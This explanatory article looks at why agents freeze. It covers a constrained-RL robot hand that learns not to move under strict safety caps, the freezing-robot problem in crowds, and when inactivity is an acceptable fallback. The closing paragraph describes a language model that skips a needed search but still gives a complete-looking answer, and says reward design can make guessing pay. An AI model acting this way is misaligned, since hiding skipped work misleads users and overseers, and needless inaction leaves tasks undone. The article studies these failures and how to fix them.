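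*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested increasingly strict caps on a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen, using constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a training algorithm designed to keep each update within the cap. Stricter caps led to fewer failures but more cautious behaviour. With a cap of 0.01, the hand learned nothing about the task and settled into a policy in which it "doesn't move".

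The paper calls this a local optimum and attributes it to the lasting influence of the agent's early failures. That explanation holds only if some policy can manipulate the pen within the same cap.

Resetting part of the network can weaken the influence of early experience, but when the researchers tried resets with another algorithm, the resets caused significantly more failures during training. They instead train the agent to recognise how safe each state is and give it this information when it chooses an action. The agent can then avoid dangerous states without avoiding movement altogether, but only if it gathers enough experience to tell safe states from dangerous ones. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) similarly warns that too large a safety penalty can prevent an agent from exploring enough.

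### The robot that freezes in a crowd

A robot can also stop without learning to prefer inactivity. Trautman and Krause described one case, the *freezing robot problem*, in 2010. A planner predicts where nearby pedestrians will go and looks for a path with an acceptable risk of collision. In a dense crowd it may find none, so the robot stops.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor 4 m wide, and two people walk towards it, 1 m and 3 m from the left wall. The planner keeps the robot's centre at least 0.5 m from each person, plus twice the standard deviation of that person's predicted position. If that deviation is 0.2 m, the robot must stay 0.9 m away from each person, which leaves a gap of 0.2 m in the middle. For a prediction further ahead, the deviation might be 0.4 m, which raises the required distance to 1.3 m, and the two forbidden zones then cover the whole corridor.

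Better predictions would reopen this corridor, but they don't always help. If four people walk side by side at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 m, their zones fill the corridor even if the planner's predictions are exact. Real pedestrians move aside for one another. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a planner therefore needs a model of how people and the robot make room for each other.

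In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent freezing earlier. Their method predicts pedestrians' paths, identifies zones where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around those zones. They combined it with a collision-avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning. Freezing fell by more than 80% in difficult scenarios, and the success rate rose by up to 50%.

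A planner that finds no safe path and a learner that prefers to wait can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies:

| | Planner finds no safe path | Learner prefers to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Why the robot stops | Every predicted path exceeds the risk limit | Waiting has a higher expected return, or training never found a better policy |
| Effect of a larger reward for arriving | None while the risk limit stays the same | May make moving worthwhile, after more training |
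| Effect of a better model of the crowd | The robot can move as soon as a path opens | The policy may need retraining to use it |
| Useful check | List the paths the planner rejected and their estimated risks | Compare the return for waiting with that of a policy that gets through |

The planner in the left column gains nothing by standing still and would take any safe path it found. A system that combines planning and learning can have both problems.

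### When is doing nothing an acceptable fallback?

Inactivity is a reasonable fallback if the task can wait and the situation stays safe while it does. A warehouse robot that stops before an unfamiliar obstacle may lose a few minutes until a person arrives. The policy fails if the robot stops at every obstacle, and it is dangerous if the robot stops in a fire exit. A car at speed needs an active fallback to stay safe, because it has to keep steering as it slows down.

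It also matters whether anyone can tell that the agent hasn't done its job. A walking robot that stands still fails visibly, but a language model that skips a necessary search still produces an answer, which may look as complete as a well-researched one. A better fallback is for the model to say that it couldn't establish the answer. That statement has to earn more reward than a wrong answer, because if both earn zero, guessing is the better choice whenever a guess has any chance of being right.
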